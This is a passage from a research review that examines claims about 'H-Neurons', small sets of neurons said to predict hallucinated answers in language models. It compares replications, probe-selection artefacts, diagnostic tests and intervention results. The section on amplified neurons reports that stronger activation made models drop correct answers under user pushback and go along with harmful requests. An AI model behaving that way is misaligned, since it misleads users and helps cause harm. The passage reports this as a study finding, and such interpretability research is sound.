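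The classifier for Llama-3.1-8B failed this test, with an accuracy of 43.1%. This result contradicts the paper's claim that H-Neurons outperform random ones in every setting. A badly placed threshold alone can't explain the failure, because a classifier that gave every response the same label would score 50%. The classifier must have flagged refusals more often than made-up answers. If the test had only a few hundred questions, chance could account for part of the shortfall.

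An independent replication, *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger*, found 38 H-Neurons in Gemma 3 4B and checked whether the original way of sampling questions had inflated the scores. Some TriviaQA questions were in both the training and test data. Removing them lowered accuracy only from 77.7% to 76.5%.

Gao and colleagues also applied the classifiers, without retraining, to the base models, which are the versions before training as chat assistants. The AUROC was above chance in all six base models on the three factual datasets, and above 0.86 on TriviaQA for both Mistral models. The later training changed the H-Neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons. These results are good evidence that the information arises while the model learns to predict text. But the comparison was with chance, not with random neurons, which might also have kept some of their predictive power.

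### False answers or hard questions?

Because of step 2, no question in the training data has both true and false answers. A neuron that responds to obscure names could therefore do well, since models tend to get questions about obscure things wrong. The test sets have the same weakness because they include only one answer per question.

Neuron activations can help predict a hallucination before the model starts its answer. *NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) reads neurons at the last token of the prompt in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. A small neural network trained on these activations predicted whether the answer to a TriviaQA question would be false, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.84. The neurons can't have been reacting to a false statement, because the model hadn't written one yet. They may indicate whether the answer is stored in the model, or only how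 obscure the question is.

Comparing true and false answers to the same question would help distinguish these possibilities. The questions that Gao and colleagues discarded, which the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, would be ideal for this.

### Amplified neurons and compliance

To find out what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues scaled their activations up and down. Stronger activation generally made the models more compliant. They accepted false premises more often, trusted misleading information in the prompt, gave up correct answers when a user objected, and went along with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote compliance in general, and that making up an answer is one form of it.

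The replication supports a small effect of this kind. In a test with misleading information in the prompt, tripling the activations of the 38 neurons in Gemma raised compliance by 4.5 percentage points. The slope was 2.09 points per unit of scaling, compared with 0.02 for random sets of 38 neurons. But 862 of the 1,000 answers stayed the same at every setting.

It also found a measurement problem. With a differently worded prompt, the amplified model often wrote out its answer instead of giving the letter of an option. The number of answers the scoring program couldn't read rose from 9 to 150, which looked like a drop in compliance. Similar format changes might also explain some of the dips in compliance that Gao and colleagues found.

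None of these tests measures how often a model answers ordinary factual questions wrongly. An effect on compliance is therefore only indirect evidence that the neurons cause hallucinations.

### Why L1 picks one of two similar neurons

The L1 penalty provides no basis for choosing between identical neurons. When two neurons are nearly identical, it usually selects one, but small chance variations in the sample can determine which.

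Ordinary linear regression shows this more simply than the logistic regression used for H-Neurons. Suppose that neurons *A* and *B* have a correlation of 0.98 with each other, that all variables have the same spread, and that the L1 price λ is 0.2. In one sample, *A* has a correlation of 0.60 with the label and *B* one of 0.59. If *A* enters alone, its best weight is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. The first bit of weight on *B* would then reduce the error at a rate of

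0.59 − 0.98 × 0.40 = 0.198.

This is just below the price of 0.2, so *B* gets no weight at all. In a second sample, the two correlations are the other way round:

| Sample | Correlations with the label (*A*, *B*) | L1 weights (*A*, *B*) | L2 weights (*A*, *B*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60, 0.59 | 0.40, 0 | 0.20, 0.19 |
| Second | 0.59, 0.60 | 0, 0.40 | 0.19, 0.20 |

With 200 examples, the two correlations often differ by 0.01 by chance alone. A researcher with the first sample would report *A* as the hallucination neuron, and one with the second would report *B*. An L2 penalty (here with a strength of 1) gives both neurons nearly the same weight in either sample.

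In the replication on Gemma, one neuron had a weight 1.65 times as large as the runner-up's, but the probe selected it at only three of the nine penalty strengths tried. The replication concludes that the neuron's large weight was likely a side effect of the L1 penalty.

### The September 2026 re-examination

Cavus and colleagues tested whether H-Neurons have this problem. They repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model, separately for TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open. The probes selected between two and nine neurons:

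| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, AUROC | 0.811 | 0.974 | 0.628 |
| MedGemma 4B, AUROC | 0.735 | 0.955 | 0.612 |

A handful of neurons therefore predicts false answers, though only weakly on NQ-Open. The paper also reports that detection on TriviaQA and BioASQ exceeded the original results, but the comparison is mismatched. It compares the AUROC's distance from 0.5 with gaps of 0.149 and 0.150, which match the original H-Neurons' accuracy lead over random neurons for Gemma-3-4B. On balanced accuracy, a fairer measure, the new probes for Gemma did worse than the original on TriviaQA (71% against 77%) and NQ-Open (63% against 71%). They did much better on BioASQ (92% against 71%), where, unlike the original probe, they were trained on biomedical questions.

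The labels also differ. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as incorrect, so some of their "hallucinated" answers may be refusals rather than false claims. Where the model often refused, part of the AUROC may come from recognising refusals.

They then applied five diagnostics, the first three to Gemma only:

| Diagnostic | Warning sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Similar neurons outside the set | More than about 30% of selected neurons have a partner with a correlation above 0.7 | 19 of 22 (86%) |
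| Selection on resampled data | Average overlap below 0.7 | 0.47 on TriviaQA, 0.69 on BioASQ, 0.45 on NQ-Open |
| Agreement with the top neurons of an L2 probe | Below 50% | 10%, 25% and 0% |
| Same intervention on random neurons in the same layers | No effect beyond that of the random neurons | Unclear, as explained below |
| Selection on other datasets and models | Average overlap at or near zero | 0 to 0.29 |

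The selection of neurons is unstable but not completely arbitrary. For ten neurons, an overlap of 0.47 (shared neurons as a fraction of those in either set) means that about six are selected again when the search is repeated on resampled data. If every selected neuron had one perfect substitute and the probe selected one of the two at random, only about five would be selected again, for an overlap of 0.33.

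In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) retrained their probes with different random seeds and measured almost the same overlap, 0.467 on average. They took this as a sign that the neurons reflect a genuine signal. Both interpretations can be right. Random selections from hundreds of thousands of neurons would hardly overlap, but a list in which four in ten neurons change between runs is a poor guide to where the information is.

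The first diagnostic is less conclusive than its result of 19 out of 22 makes it look. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share about half their variation, and the other half may be what predicts the label. If one of them has a correlation of 0.8 with the label, the other's could be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.99. CETT can also create correlations by itself, because it divides the value for every neuron in a layer by the length of the same output. When that length shrinks, all the neurons' scores rise together.

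Some of the neurons selected as hallucination detectors on one dataset are also selected on another. Gemma's sets for TriviaQA and BioASQ share four neurons, while random sets of that size would share about 0.0002 on average. Three of the neurons selected in Gemma on TriviaQA were also selected in MedGemma on BioASQ. But Gemma's sets for BioASQ and NQ-Open share none.

Even so, a probe trained on NQ-Open detected false answers on BioASQ with an AUROC of 0.809. Two sets of neurons with none in common can therefore perform the same task, which is stronger evidence against localisation than the correlations are.

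### Does suppressing the neurons change factual accuracy?

Cavus and colleagues also claim to confirm that H-Neurons affect the model's behaviour beyond what random neurons would do. They set the selected neurons to zero or doubled their activations, and measured the share of correct answers on 500 questions with five random seeds:

| | Gemma, TriviaQA | MedGemma, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| H-Neurons unchanged | 0.496 | 0.486 |
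| H-Neurons set to zero | 0.472 | 0.477 |
| H-Neurons doubled | 0.490 | 0.467 |
| "Random baseline" | 0.482 | 0.504 |

Suppression lowered accuracy by 2.4 and 0.9 percentage points. Both drops were statistically significant (*p* < 0.001 and *p* = 0.026), but the test compared suppression only with the unchanged model. The claim about random neurons depends on the last row, which the paper doesn't define.

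This row seems to give the accuracy after equally many random neurons in the same layers are set to zero. If so, suppressing random neurons lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 1.4 points, more than half of the H-Neurons' effect. On BioASQ it raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the H-Neurons' effect and in the opposite direction. Accuracy was still lower with the H-Neurons suppressed than with random ones, by 1.0 points on TriviaQA and 2.7 on BioASQ, but the paper doesn't test whether these differences could be due to chance.

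The row could also report how well random neurons detect hallucinations, rather than the effect of intervening on them. The documentation of hprobes, the group's software, describes an evaluation step that returns the AUROC of the H-Neurons together with a "random neuron baseline". Both 0.482 and 0.504 are close to 0.5, the AUROC expected of a useless detector. If the figures come from this step, the table has no comparison with random interventions. On either reading, the table doesn't establish an effect specific to H-Neurons.

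The direction of the effect is another problem. If these neurons cause false answers, suppressing them should make the model more accurate, but it lowered accuracy. Doubling their activations also lowered accuracy, as one might expect if any disturbance does slight damage. The scoring of refusals makes these results even harder to interpret. If suppression makes a model less compliant, the model may say "I don't know" more often, and Cavus and colleagues would count that as lower accuracy even if it made up fewer answers.

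A clearer test would count false answers and refusals separately and use several random sets of neurons, since a single set may be unusual. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) looks for neurons associated with invented references. It repeats its random control five times and checks that the model's output keeps the required format.

Two other studies found no reliable effect on factual accuracy. Vaddi and Vaddi scaled H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3 in three models. Setting them to zero changed the rate of wrong answers by 0.19 percentage points (*p* = 0.316), and no factor changed it by as much as one point. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) intervened on neurons that predicted wrong answers to medical questions. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant advantage over control interventions in any of 16 combinations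 of model and dataset, although some combinations had too few wrong answers for a sensitive test. The evidence that H-Neurons influence compliance is therefore much better than the evidence that they influence factual accuracy.

### Wrong answers to other kinds of question

Vaddi and Vaddi mainly studied whether H-Neurons found in one domain work in another. They trained probes in five models on general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgements and flaws in computer code. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain but only 0.563 across domains. They conclude that each domain has its own hallucination neurons.

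The type of task may explain why this result differs from the successful transfer from TriviaQA to biomedical questions. Both of those datasets ask for short facts, whereas the finance task was to judge the sentiment of a sentence and the code task was to say whether a program was vulnerable. A wrong answer about sentiment or vulnerability is an error but not necessarily a made-up fact.

A probe can also predict errors on a two-option task without detecting anything like hallucination. If a model calls almost every action morally acceptable, nearly all its errors will be on unacceptable actions, and a neuron that responds to violence could predict them. The same neuron would be useless for predicting errors in code. Some probes were reliably wrong on another task, which could happen if the model had the opposite bias there. In one model, the probe trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on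 moral judgements (chance is 0.5).

Probes transferred best between law and science, with average AUROCs of 0.698 and 0.722. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that this is because both domains require structured reasoning. Both datasets also consist of multiple-choice questions, so the shared format could explain the transfer too.

### Random neurons catch up in larger sets

Vankadaru and colleagues compared selected and random neurons in sets of different sizes, using three medical models and Llama-3.1-8B. They ranked the neurons in the best layer of each model by AUROC. Selection helped mainly in sets of fewer than about 50 neurons, and by about 300 neurons the random sets performed as well as the selected ones. They conclude that information about hallucination is spread over many neurons.

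Their headline scores have a serious weakness, however. They combined four sets of medical questions that differed greatly in difficulty. The model Meditron got 74% of the questions in one set wrong and only 5% in another, so a probe could do well just by recognising which set a question came from. The paper's counts make it possible to calculate the AUROC of a classifier that knows only this:

| Model | Knowing only the question set | Probe on neurons |
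|---|---|---|
| PMC-LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.767 |
| Meditron | 0.77 | 0.796 |
| BioMistral | 0.72 | 0.808 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.863 |

In the first two models, recognising which set a question came from could account for almost the entire score. Exam questions and questions about research abstracts look so different that a few hundred random neurons could easily tell them apart. When Vankadaru and colleagues trained and tested the probe on one set at a time, Meditron's AUROC was only 0.612 and 0.582 on the two sets of exam questions.

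NeuroActiSep avoids this problem by testing on one dataset at a time. To rank the neurons, Derogar Odolou and colleagues used 8,000 prompts about simple facts, half of which the model had answered falsely. They scored each neuron by

$$R_j=\left|\,\overline{\delta}_{j}^{\,\text{false}}-\overline{\delta}_{j}^{\,\text{true}}\right|\,\lVert w_j\rVert$$

where δⱼ is the neuron's activation minus one of the values from which the layer computes it, and the bars over δⱼ stand for averages over false and true answers. As in CETT, ‖*w*ⱼ‖ measures how strongly the neuron can affect the layer's output.

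They first compared large sets of a few thousand neurons on the same kind of prompts, using held-out data:

| Neurons given to the probe | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random, average of 50 sets | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Lowest-ranked | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

The ranking clearly separates informative neurons from useless ones, yet a random set of the same size does slightly better than the top-ranked neurons. As with Probeless in BERT, this is probably because the top neurons carry mostly the same information, while the random set includes enough informative neurons and carries more varied information.

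They then applied the ranking to new datasets and trained probes on sets of 4 to 256 selected neurons. For each size, they also drew 250 random sets with the same number of neurons from each layer as the selected set, so the selected neurons could not do better only because they came from better layers. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average in every model at every size, and their lead was largest in the smallest sets. A probe on 16 selected neurons did better than a linear probe on the model's entire final state.

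The advantage was less consistent on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Selection helped with up to 64 neurons in Mistral, helped slightly with up to 128 in Llama, and never helped in Qwen.

These results explain how H-Neurons can beat random neurons by a wide margin without being the only neurons that carry the information. The original sets have about nine neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, 35 in Gemma-3-4B and 160 in Mistral-7B, and the choice of neurons matters in sets this small. Random sets must be larger to predict as well, much as 100 random neurons usually beat the sentiment neuron. Comparing H-Neurons only with equally small random sets shows that the search found efficient predictors, but not how many other neurons carry the same information.
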